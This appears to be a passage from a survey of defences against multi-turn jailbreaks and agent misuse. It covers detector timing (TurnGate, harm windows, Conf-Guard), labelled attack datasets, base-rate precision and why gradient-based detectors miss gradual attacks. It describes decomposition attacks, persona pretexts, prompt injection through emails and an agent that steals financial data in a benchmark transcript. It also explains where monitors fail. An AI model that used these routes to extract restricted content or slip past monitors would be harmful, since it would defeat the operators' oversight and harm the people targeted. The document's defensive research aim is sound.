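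Most of the useful evidence comes from the completed request. Suppose a filter reads the rewritten version of each context-dependent message and flags 40% of the attacks and 1% of the benign messages. A flag then multiplies the odds of an attack by 40. Combined with the factor of 1.5 from the reference itself, this raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 38%. The reference contributes little to that figure, but it must be resolved before the filter can assess the request.

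More than half of these flags would still be false alarms, so the detector also needs other evidence from the conversation, such as repeated attempts after a refusal, and the rules that apply to the particular chatbot. Before it steps in, it must also check whether the reply would complete the harm. For the shop, the rewritten request and the rule about refund limits may be enough. The assistant can then say that larger refunds need a manager's approval, without giving the figure.

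## When should the defence step in?

In the refund example, the assistant reveals nothing secret until its fifth reply. A detector that blocks the conversation at turn three correctly identifies this customer as an attacker, but it would also block honest customers who ask the same three questions about a delayed refund. A detector that first flags the conversation at turn six is also correct, but by then the customer has the figure. A test that only checks whether the detector flagged the attack at some point would count both as successes.

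Recall and AUC don't measure when a defence steps in. An AUC for whole conversations is usually calculated from each conversation's highest score, which is the same whether it came at the start or at the end.

A detector that blocks a real attacker early has reacted to messages that honest users also send, so it will probably block some of those users too. A late alarm may still help a company close an account or fix a weakness, but it can't take back an answer the model has already given.

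### TurnGate: blocking the reply that completes the harm

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a detector meant to find the right turn at which to step in. Before the user sees the chatbot's candidate reply, TurnGate reads it together with the whole conversation, then either passes it on or blocks it.

Let g be the user's harmful goal, and let xₜ be the conversation up to turn t, including the candidate reply. Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if a capable person could achieve g with the information in xₜ, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn, when the detector should block, is

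t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

If no turn meets this condition, t* is infinite and the detector should never block. This applies to honest conversations and to attacks that fail.

In the refund example, t* is 5 because the fifth reply contains the figure. If the assistant had said only that large refunds take longer, t* would be infinite, even if the customer had typed the same words. A detector that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish the two cases. TurnGate doesn't have access to g at run time, so it has to learn to recognise closure from examples.

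Shen and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset. They started with 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity, and 400 harmless ones with similar vocabulary. For each harmful request, an automated attacker asked GPT-5.2 a series of innocuous-looking questions. It tried several questions at each point, and when the model refused or gave a useless answer, it returned to an earlier point and tried another branch. After each reply, a language model judged whether the attacker now had enough information. If so, the search stopped, and the path to that reply became one attack in the dataset, with its last turn labelled t*. The researchers checked these labels with a second model and confirmed that the attacker still had insufficient information at the turn before t*.

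The same software also asked about the harmless requests over several turns until it had a full answer. With 20 conversations per request, the dataset has 8,000 attacks and 8,000 benign conversations. The benign ones are hard to classify because they share vocabulary with the attacks. One is an academic discussion of drug trafficking that three other detectors blocked, each at a different turn.

The closure labels are estimates. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that how much information an attacker needs depends on what the attacker already knows, so an expert might reach closure sooner than a beginner. Some attacks are also less subtle than the dataset's purpose suggests. In one example printed in the paper, the last message openly states a criminal purpose, so a good single-prompt filter should have caught it.

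The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages. They first used labelled turns to teach it to pass everything before t* and block at t*. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing replies before closure and blocking exactly at closure, and to penalise it for blocking too early, letting the closing reply through, or blocking a benign conversation.

The table shows results on conversations about requests that the training had not covered.

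| Detector | Benign conversations blocked | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at t* | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the whole conversation | 17.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without the closure labels | 39.1% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
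| TurnGate after the first stage | 16.0% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate after both stages | 16.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |

The fourth row shows why the closure labels matter. This model learned which conversations were attacks but not when they became dangerous. It blocked most attacks too early and also blocked 39.1% of the benign conversations.

The second stage of training cut TurnGate's misses by 20.2 percentage points. Of these, 13.1 points became early blocks and 7.1 became blocks at the right turn, so the training mainly made TurnGate act sooner. False alarms hardly increased. The scores imply that TurnGate's early blocks came, on average, a little less than halfway to the closure turn.

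The results don't show how much reading the replies helps, although the paper's argument depends on it. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the replies than when it didn't, but the two versions also had different instructions. The version that read the replies had to judge whether the latest reply was harmful, while the other had to judge whether the user's requests were leading towards harm. All the trained detectors read the replies, so they can't be compared with one that didn't.

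A false-positive rate of 16.6% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but ordinary traffic contains fewer conversations this difficult. Detectors trained on a single subject did better on that subject. The chemistry detector blocked 2.6% of the benign chemistry conversations and missed 11.8% of the attacks, while the cybersecurity detector blocked 7.1% and missed 20.8%. But the chemistry detector missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks and the cybersecurity detector missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, so much of what they learned must be specific to the subject.

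Shen and colleagues also let the automated attacker respond to TurnGate's decisions. After a block, the attacker could go back to an earlier turn and try a different route. It succeeded on 26% of the requests in one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% in five rounds. That is somewhat below the 78% (1 − 0.74⁵) expected if each round had an independent 26% chance of success. Intention Analysis, a defence that asks a language model to infer the user's purpose, let nearly 77% of requests through after five rounds.

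### The harm window: allowing a range of turns

Expecting a defence to step in at a single correct turn is strict, especially when the harm happens in stages. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) accept a range of turns instead. They study AI agents, which write replies and also act through tools such as email.

Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. Of these, 1,165 are either decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, or ordinary tasks with the same structure. Another 582 are attacks with harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 are attacks in which the agent refuses partway through. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email.

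The researchers mark three points in each harmful transcript:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action.
- O is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal.
- O_exec is the first use of a tool at or after O, which normally carries out that goal.

A defence should step in during the harm window, W = [E, O_exec]. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, an agent helps to steal a company's financial data. It drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it to staff at message 25, commits to passing the stolen data to the attacker at message 67, and does so at message 68. The window runs from the first commitment (E = 25) to the transfer of the data (O_exec = 68). An alarm at message 14 is too early, because an unsent draft has harmed nobody, and one at message 71 is too late, because the attacker already has the data.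 The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injection.

If F is the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm, the aim is to

maximise P(F is in W | attack), subject to P(any alarm | benign) ≤ 0.10

The first probability is the timing score. Recall is the sum of the early, well-timed and late alarms, so a monitor can have high recall but a poor timing score.

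Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them general-purpose models with different instructions. The table shows the results on decomposition attacks for four configurations that used Google's Gemma 4 26B.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Recall | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads everything and judges the overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
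| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations and judges only those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing of the four. Even the best timing score is below 50%, and it is probably an overestimate because the researchers chose the threshold for each score using the test data. Choosing the threshold in advance lowered the Gemma monitors' scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

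Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, but many of these were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found only one where the transcript so far contained nothing harmful. Many of the others flagged preparation, such as the draft email. A company might well want an alarm at that point, as long as the monitor doesn't also flag honest users' drafts.

The definition of the window also makes some monitors look worse. The window opens with a message from the agent, so a monitor gets no credit for flagging the user's request just before it, even though the earlier alarm gives the company more time to act. Most of the second monitor's early alarms flagged such requests, and adjusting the scores for these alarms brought it about level with the third. In a separate analysis, accepting alarms up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage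 points.

The start of the window is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose E for the decomposition attacks. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same transcripts and chose exactly the same message in 27. Gemma wrote the agent's messages and knew the attacker's goal, so the simulated agent sometimes worked towards the goal before the user had asked for it. A real agent might reach the first harmful step later.

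Judging actions instead of intent makes a much bigger difference for prompt injection, where the user has asked for nothing wrong. The monitor that judged the overall intent had an AUC of 0.521, close to guessing, while the one that judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985.

The transcripts with refusals test whether a monitor detects that the harm has been averted. When the agent refused the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, since there was nothing left to block. The alarms could still help a company that wants to know who keeps making harmful requests, because people often try again after a refusal.

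### Conf-Guard: a threshold with a guarantee

TurnGate and the harm window penalise both early and late alarms, while Conf-Guard sets a limit only on late ones. Conf-Guard uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past scores into a guarantee about new cases without assuming a particular distribution for the scores.

The developer needs a detector and a calibration set of known attacks, each with its first harmful reply marked. The detector gives every turn a risk score, and the software ends the conversation when the score reaches the threshold. (Strictly, Zhang and colleagues use a safety score that falls as the danger rises, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

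For attack i, let Mᵢ be the highest risk score up to and including the first harmful reply. The software checks each reply before showing it, so it stops the attack in time if Mᵢ reaches the threshold. An attack that never produces a harmful reply counts as stopped in time at any threshold.

With n calibration attacks and a target of γ, the rule is to choose the highest threshold that stops at least γ(n + 1) of them in time. For 19 attacks and a target of 90%, that is

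0.90 × (19 + 1) = 18

The threshold must therefore stop at least 18 of the 19 attacks, so the developer sets it to the second-lowest value of M. If the lowest three values are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.47, the threshold is 0.42, which stops every attack except the one with 0.31. A threshold of 0.47 would stop only 17.

The guarantee comes from treating the next attack as the twentieth. If it comes from the same source as the other 19, its M is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It gets through only if its M is below the second lowest of the original 19, which would make it the lowest or second lowest of the 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%, so the threshold stops a new attack in time with a probability of at least 90%.

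A very small calibration set makes the rule very strict. With nine attacks, the threshold must stop all nine. With eight, it would have to stop 8.1, which is impossible. The rule then ends every conversation at the start, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the chatbot unusable.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The developer has only one set, and its attacks may happen to be unusually easy to detect. With 19 attacks and no tied scores, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting threshold stops fewer than 80% of new attacks. Larger sets reduce this risk. Zhang and colleagues used between 168 and 416 calibration attacks, although in one test they got similar results with 60.

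### What happens when the attackers change

The guarantee assumes that the calibration attacks and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This would be true if a company picked attackers at random from one pool, then used some of their conversations for calibration and the rest as the new attacks. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, so this assumption is much more realistic than the one behind the CUSUM proof, which requires independent measurements.

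Real attackers don't come from the company's pool, though. They can look for methods that the calibration set lacks, or repeat whatever got past the detector last time. Updating the chatbot could also invalidate the threshold, since the calibration conversations contain the old version's replies.

Zhang and colleagues calibrated detectors on 10 attack strategies and tested them on three unfamiliar ones, including Crescendo and ActorAttack. The detectors met their targets in most cases, but some fell short, including one based on Llama Prompt Guard 2. This is a fairly mild test, because the same Gemini model wrote the attacks in both groups. People who invent a new strategy may also differ in their wording, subjects and patience.

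### How many honest users does the threshold stop?

The guarantee covers only attacks. How many benign conversations Conf-Guard ends by mistake depends on how well the detector separates them from attacks. Zhang and colleagues show the false-positive rate for a 90% target only on graphs, but they give exact figures for how many attacks get through at several fixed false-positive rates. The table shows their results for a version that combines WildGuard, an open guard model, with a measure of how unusual each reply is. The researchers told the chatbot to comply with harmful requests on the final turn, so that its own refusals would block fewer attacks.

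| Test conversations | Attacks getting through at a 1% false-positive rate | At 5% | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks and real benign chats | 75.3% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Attacks and benign chats written by Gemini | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Attacks and benign chats written by GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

On the human-written attacks, Conf-Guard still let 19.1% through when it ended 15% of the benign conversations, so a target of stopping 90% of attacks would probably end more than 15% of benign conversations. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Conf-Guard could guarantee stopping only 44.5% of these attacks. On the GPT-4.1 conversations, it could guarantee 97% at the same rate, so a 90% target would end at most 5% of the benign conversations.

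The test with real chats is the better guide to actual use, because real users are much less predictable than those in the generated benign conversations, who ask for information about a subject such as travel or sport. But it had only 89 attacks and 89 benign conversations, so its percentages are imprecise.

### Refuse, answer cautiously, end the chat or send it for review?

Most of these results assume that an alarm ends the conversation. This simplifies the tests, but it means the defence responds to a weak suspicion as it would to near certainty.

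Refusing only the latest message is milder, because an honest user can explain or rephrase the request and carry on. An attacker can do the same. In the THRD tests, some attackers recovered after a refusal when the system didn't make it permanent, and TurnGate's results against repeated attempts suggest the same problem. A service that refuses single messages should therefore keep a record of the refusals and become stricter as they accumulate.

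Ending the chat prevents further attempts in that conversation, but it also discards everything the chatbot had learned about an honest user's problem, which can be a serious loss after an hour of work. A determined attacker loses less, and can open a new chat and repeat the messages that worked.

A more cautious answer could give general information but leave out the detail that would complete the harm. This would suit TurnGate, because its detector already has the candidate reply and has found that sending it would complete the harm. In the refund example, the assistant could explain how approvals work but leave out the figure. Shen and colleagues suggest removing dangerous details, offering a safe alternative or asking the user to clarify, but TurnGate can only pass or block a reply. *TRACE* does give limited answers at its middle risk level.

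A rough calculation shows when caution makes sense. Suppose that fully answering an attacker costs 100 units of harm and a cautious answer costs 10, because it may still help a little. Suppose also that refusing an honest user costs 10 and giving one a cautious answer costs 2. If p is the probability that the user is an attacker, the expected costs are

- full answer: 100p
- cautious answer: 10p + 2(1 − p)
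- refusal: 10(1 − p)

The cautious answer has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 2% and 44%. In the invented example of 10,000 conversations, 14% of the flagged ones were attacks, which is well inside that range. A company that refused every flagged request would choose the response with the higher loss in most cases.

The result depends on how bad the harm could be. If the two losses from answering an attacker were 100 times larger, as they might be for questions about biological weapons, refusal would have the lowest expected loss whenever p was above about 0.8%. With the same detector, a cautious answer could therefore be the better choice on one subject and a refusal on another.

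Having a person review a conversation after the service has replied doesn't interrupt an honest user, and the reviewer can look at evidence that the detector can't weigh properly. But a later review can't undo an answer or recover stolen data. If the service holds the reply until the review is finished, the user has to wait.

Reviewers also have limited time. Pramod and colleagues account for this by allowing at most 10% of benign transcripts to raise a false alarm. At that rate, 990 of the 9,900 benign conversations in the example would go to reviewers, who would need more than 80 hours to read them at five minutes each. They also cite an earlier study of AI agents in which reviewers could check only 2% of transcripts.

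## What data do these detectors need?

Developers need labelled conversations to train a detector, set its threshold and measure its errors. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so researchers mostly stage their own, and a detector can learn the habits of whoever staged them. Benign conversations are plentiful, but most are private, and few resemble an attack closely enough to be a useful test.

### Three kinds of label

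A conversation label marks a whole conversation as an attack or as benign. A turn label does the same for one message. A closure label marks the turn at which the user first has enough information to do harm.

In the refund example, the conversation is an attack and closure comes at turn five, but the labels for individual turns are less clear. An annotator who has read only the first three messages would probably mark the third as harmless, while one who knows what the customer wants might mark it as part of the attack.

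Labels for whole conversations are the easiest to produce. If researchers tell a program to pursue a harmful goal, they already know that the result is an attack. They still have to check whether it worked, and they usually leave this to a language model. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of two classifiers and found 84.5% agreement with one but only 69.1% with the other, Llama Guard 3.

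Labelling individual turns takes much more work. For *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) asked ten clinical psychologists to play patients in conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Three other psychologists then labelled 1,134 user messages from 67 of these conversations as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk to others. They made 3,402 judgements, but by majority vote only 3.7% of the messages, or about 42, showed a risk.

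Closure labels are the hardest to produce, because the annotator has to know the attacker's goal, read the replies and understand the subject well enough to judge whether the replies give enough information to achieve that goal. Shen and colleagues used a language model to assign these labels for TurnGate's dataset. Each label also applies only to the replies in its transcript. If a developer sends the same messages to a newer chatbot, closure may come at a different turn or not at all.

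### How far do annotators agree?

Studies of mental-health chatbots give some idea. They usually report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when nearly every message is safe, because two people who each marked a random 96% of messages as safe would agree on about 92% of all messages.

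The three *MindGuard* psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the messages, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57. They disagreed about more than 60 messages, while the majority labelled only about 42 unsafe. A detector's measured recall on this dataset therefore depends heavily on disputed cases.

Other studies found similar levels of agreement. In *PsyGUARD* (2024), three trained annotators labelled suicide risk in counselling data and reached kappas between 0.51 and 0.57 in trial rounds. The team then discussed the disagreements and revised the categories. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters reached 0.79 when sorting 94 items into seven categories, but only 0.59 on a question about crisis resources.

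Annotators may also see more of the conversation than the detector will. Farinhas and colleagues had psychologists judge each message using only the conversation up to that point. But they labelled the training data with a language model that saw all the user's messages, including later ones, because they expected this to give better labels. A detector trained this way may learn to raise alarms at messages that look suspicious only in hindsight. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators first labelled each turn using only the conversation so far, then separately rated how the chatbot had handled any risk in the conversation as a whole.

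### Attacks written by people

The best-known collection of human attacks is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which contains 537 successful attacks with 2,912 user messages. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) describe how the company Scale AI produced it in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer from a model with added defences. Up to three people tried each request, and another person and GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

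Successful attempts took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and together took well over 100 hours, not counting failed attempts and checks. Biosecurity was harder because the testers had no technical training in it. They spent 240 hours on 43 questions.

The public version of MHJ leaves out all the chatbots' replies, so researchers can't use it to train a detector that reads them or to find where closure occurred. With advice from lawyers, Li and colleagues also removed sensitive and export-controlled material, including many requests about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, where a missed attack could do the most damage. The testers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada, so MHJ may be a poor guide to attacks in other languages.

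MHJ also contains fewer gradual attacks than its name suggests. The testers labelled each attack with its main tactic, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals. Only 109 of the 537 attacks (20%) rely mainly on turns that seem harmless individually. Another 156 disguise the harmful content, for example with symbols or synonyms, and 146 ask for it directly. A detector could therefore catch most of the attacks in MHJ and still miss every one like the refund customer's.

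### Attacks written by models

Software can produce attacks far more cheaply than people can. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) introduced SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 multi-turn examples based on 600 harmful instructions. A language model found the point in each conversation where the chatbot first gave a harmful reply, and the researchers inserted a refusal there. The public release has about 2,280 entries.

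XGuard-Train is much larger, with 30,695 conversations averaging 5.1 turns each. Rahman and colleagues generated them from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories. They also replaced the harmful replies with refusals, which suits training a chatbot to refuse. But a detector that reads the replies could learn to treat a refusal as the sign of an attack, and so miss successful attacks, which may contain no refusals.

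A large dataset can still lack variety, because one program tends to produce one style of attack. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, whose examples come from ActorAttack. ActorAttack's success rate then fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, and Crescendo's from 60.0% to 12.0%, but the success rate of the team's own attack, X-Teaming, rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. This experiment trained a chatbot rather than a separate detector, but *TRACE* and TurnGate also did worse on kinds of attack that their training had not covered.

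Some kinds of attack have no public dataset. Corll found none for multi-turn attacks that use stock prompt-injection phrases, and so assembled conversations from single sentences.

### STREAM: labels for every turn

In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present STREAM, a method that uses 2,177 conversations in which programs such as ActorAttack attacked GPT-4 models. Human annotators judged whether each message and reply showed an intent to attack. If so, they assigned it to one or more of 37 categories, from tax evasion to human trafficking, and rated its severity from 0 to 10.

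The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start, so their labels may reflect suspicions that nobody could have had at the time. Kuo and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation for each label. The researchers trained a small moderator model on the labels and explanations. When the moderator detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's latest message, and the chatbot decides what to do. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded.

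| Moderator | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76% | 58% | 98% |
| The same small model without STREAM's training | 82% | 58% | 98% |
| STREAM | 18% | 14% | 90% |

The last two rows show how much the training data contributed, because the underlying model is the same. STREAM cut the average success rate from 83.3% to 40.7%, but it hardly affected X-Teaming. It was also less effective for o4-mini, where the average fell from 84.7% to 54.7%. (The paper gives 58.0%, which doesn't match its figures for the three attacks.)

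Every conversation in the training set was an attack, so the set contains harmless turns but no benign conversations. The moderator also has instructions to issue a warning when in doubt. Kuo and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in benign conversations. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's score on the MMLU exam fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, so the warnings probably interfered with some ordinary questions.

### Benign conversations that resemble attacks

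If the attacks in a dataset have five turns and the benign conversations have two, a detector can get an excellent score by counting turns. Conversation length distorted the results of the first *PsychoPass* experiment in this way, and Mishra and colleagues decided against using a collection based on *CoSafe* as their main comparison because it had a similar problem.

Sheta and colleagues chose benign conversations to match the lengths of the attacks in MHJ. Their sample of 2,000 includes 740 conversations with two or three user messages, 680 of medium length and 580 long ones. They had first used 183 benign conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly two turns long and about subjects like cooking and travel. A threshold set using these conversations flagged more than 90% of the real conversations.

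However, a matched sample doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Sheta and colleagues left out conversations with a single user message, and a service might have many of these. A developer therefore needs a matched sample to check what the detector has learned, and a random sample of the service's own traffic to estimate how many false alarms it will raise.

The harmless conversations must also cover the same subjects as the attacks. If all the conversations about poisons are attacks, the detector will learn to flag any conversation about poisons. To avoid this, TurnGate's dataset includes harmless requests that share technical terms with the harmful ones.

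Harmless conversations in the training data need to match the attacks in the reasons users give for asking, as well as in vocabulary. X-Teaming's attacks include users posing as a film director developing a plot, a chemistry student with a laboratory project, a journalist and a museum curator. Real directors, students and journalists ask chatbots about the same subjects. If these roles appear in the training data only in attacks, the detector will learn that a user who mentions a novel or an exam is probably lying.

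The benign data should therefore include whole conversations with users such as a novelist who wants to write a believable poisoning, a nurse who asks about fatal doses and a student revising the history of chemical warfare. Whole conversations are needed because an honest user's questions often get more specific too. Without this data, a detector can raise false alarms like those of Corll's detector, which came from role-play, discussions of what AI systems can do, and stories with authority figures.

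Specialists can help decide which alarming-sounding messages are harmless. The psychologists who worked on *MindGuard* classed "I'm drowning in work" as safe, along with accounts of past trauma that show no sign of current risk.

Better examples can't resolve every case, because a novelist and a poisoner could send identical messages. Only facts outside the transcript would distinguish them.

### Real conversations and invented ones

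WildChat, with about 838,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, is a common source of real benign data. Nobody has checked that every conversation in it is harmless, so researchers have to decide whether to filter it. Corll used only conversations in which every turn was marked as non-toxic. This probably removed some attacks, but also some of the harmless conversations that are hardest to classify. Sheta and colleagues didn't filter their sample, and found jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text in it.

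Attacks hidden in the benign test data can inflate a detector's measured false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 supposedly benign conversations are really attacks and the detector catches 90 of them, the test counts those 90 correct alarms as errors, which adds 0.9 percentage points to the rate.

Generated conversations come with known labels, but they make the task too easy. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an AUC of about 1.0 on generated conversations. On attacks written by people, Llama Guard 3's AUC fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was still 0.997. Generated data can still be useful for training, since Mishra and colleagues' own neural network was trained only on such data and scored 0.919 on the human-written attacks.

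Privacy limits the use of real conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and families, and a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. Removing more details protects the user but can damage the data. If an editor deletes a company's name from turn two, a detector can't link "their warehouse" in turn six to that company. Using the same invented name throughout would preserve the link, but an unusual combination of facts could still identify the user.

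A company that runs a chatbot may be able to study conversations that it couldn't publish. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, reports that the developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, trained its underlying model on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed. Outside researchers usually can't get such data, so they can't easily check a company's claims about its detector. The *MindGuard* team had psychologists play patients, which is a reasonable compromise because it produces realistic conversations without exposing anyone's treatment. But it is expensive, because each conversation takes 25 minutes and includes at least ten user messages.

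### When one conversation in 10,000 is an attack

Corll's detector had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Suppose it achieved the same rates on a service where one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. If π is the share of conversations that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

In 10,000 conversations, the detector would catch 0.908 attacks on average and flag about 120 benign conversations (9,999 × 0.012). Its precision would be about 0.75% (0.908 ÷ 120.9). The table shows how precision changes when only the share of attacks changes.

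| Share of conversations that are attacks | Precision | Flags for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (Corll's test) | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.75% | 133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | about 1,320 |

If one in 10,000 conversations is an attack, a service with a million conversations a day would have 100 attacks. The detector would catch about 91 of them and flag about 12,000 benign conversations. Reviewing these false alarms at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours a day.

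The true rate of attacks is unknown and surely differs between services. A rate near one in 10,000 conversations would explain why researchers stage attacks instead of looking for real ones. At that rate, WildChat would contain only about 84 attacks, and finding as many as MHJ has would mean searching more than five million conversations.

For half of the flags to be correct at this rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign conversation in 11,000. If a detector raises no false alarms in n benign conversations, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. To show that a detector is this accurate, a developer would therefore need about 33,000 benign conversations without a single false alarm. Corll's test had 10,066, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.03%.

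A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations can raise precision. If it kept 90% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, precision would rise from 0.75% to about 40%, while recall would fall to about 82%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a novelist's conversation that triggers a false alarm in one detector is likely to trigger one in another.

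## Which gradual attacks do they miss, and why?

Corll's phrase-matching detector caught none of the gradual attacks in SafeMTData, because their wording contained nothing it could match. A detector that examines the chatbot's internal calculations might depend less on wording. Sheta and colleagues tested such a detector on whole conversations, and it also failed on gradual attacks.

### GradSafe: reading a model's gradients

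Researchers introduced the GradSafe detector in 2024 to check single prompts. It uses the model's gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would change the model's error on a given text. GradSafe adds "Sure" after the prompt, as if the model had agreed to help, and calculates the gradient for that answer.

A safety-trained model is unlikely to agree to a harmful request, so its parameters would have to change in particular ways to make "Sure" a likely answer. These changes are similar for many different harmful prompts, and unlike the changes for harmless ones. GradSafe averages the gradients of some known harmful prompts to get a reference direction g, using only the parameters that separate the two groups best. The score of a text x is

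S(x) = cos(gradient for x followed by "Sure", g)

A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The model doesn't have to write a reply, so the check can run before the chatbot answers.

Sheta and colleagues extended GradSafe to conversations with a sliding window. At each turn, the window contains up to W of the user's most recent messages. GradSafe scores every window, and the conversation gets the highest of these scores. In the refund example with W = 3, the windows would be message 1, then messages 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With W = 1, GradSafe scores each message separately. Another version joins all the user's messages and scores them once. None of the versions uses the chatbot's replies.

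### From 0.98 to 0.31

The researchers tested these versions on the 537 human-written attacks in MHJ and on a set of Crescendo attacks. The table shows the AUC for two chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Text scored at once | Llama: human attacks, invented benign chats | Llama: human attacks, WildChat | Llama: Crescendo attacks, WildChat | Qwen: human attacks, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
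| One message | – | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three messages | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven messages | – | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All messages | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The AUC for three-message windows fell from 0.98 to 0.76 when real benign chats replaced invented ones. The threshold that worked best on the invented data flagged 8.7% of the invented benign chats and 90.9% of the real ones. With a new threshold that flagged 10% of the real benign chats, the best version caught 50.8% of the human-written attacks, and the version that scored all the messages together caught 32.0%.

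On Llama, GradSafe detected attacks less well when given more context, even in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the history should matter most. In those conversations, its AUC was 0.86 on single messages and 0.74 on the full history. GradSafe probably responds to the messages closest to the harmful aim, and it may also respond to the style of a jailbreak. On single messages, it did worst on direct requests for the harmful content (0.76) and best on attacks that inject instructions (0.90), although there were only 32 injection attacks.

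The order was reversed on Qwen, where the full history did best. The differences between the versions there are small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal is less certain than the fall to near chance. Llama's threshold from the invented chats didn't carry over either. On Qwen, it flagged between 39% and 83% of the real chats, depending on the version.

In the Crescendo test, an automated attacker pursued 200 harmful goals against Llama and succeeded with 149. The main result excludes the other 51 runs, which crashed. GradSafe scored a successful attack higher than an ordinary chat only about half the time when scoring single messages, and less than a third of the time with longer windows. An attacker who knew nothing about GradSafe would therefore get past it.

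Conversation length may account for part of this result. The successful attacks averaged 3.1 user messages, but Sheta and colleagues compared them with benign conversations matched in length to the human-written attacks, which average 5.4. A longer conversation has more windows, so its maximum score is likely to be higher. If every message's score came from the same distribution, a three-message attack would outscore a five-message chat only 3 times in 8, for an AUC of 0.375. The single-message result may therefore be slightly better than it looks. But length is unlikely to explain everything, because the version that scores all the messages together takes no maximum, and its AUC was still 0.32.

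The researchers also tried three repairs, and none beat the ordinary three-message version:

- The contrastive variants compared each score with a baseline for the surrounding context, by subtraction or as a ratio. The idea resembles scoring a message with and without its context to find indirection. The AUC fell from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, so removing the context seems to have removed some of the evidence too.
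- Another variant removed the gradient directions typical of benign conversations. In a trial with 120 attacks and 120 benign chats, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70.
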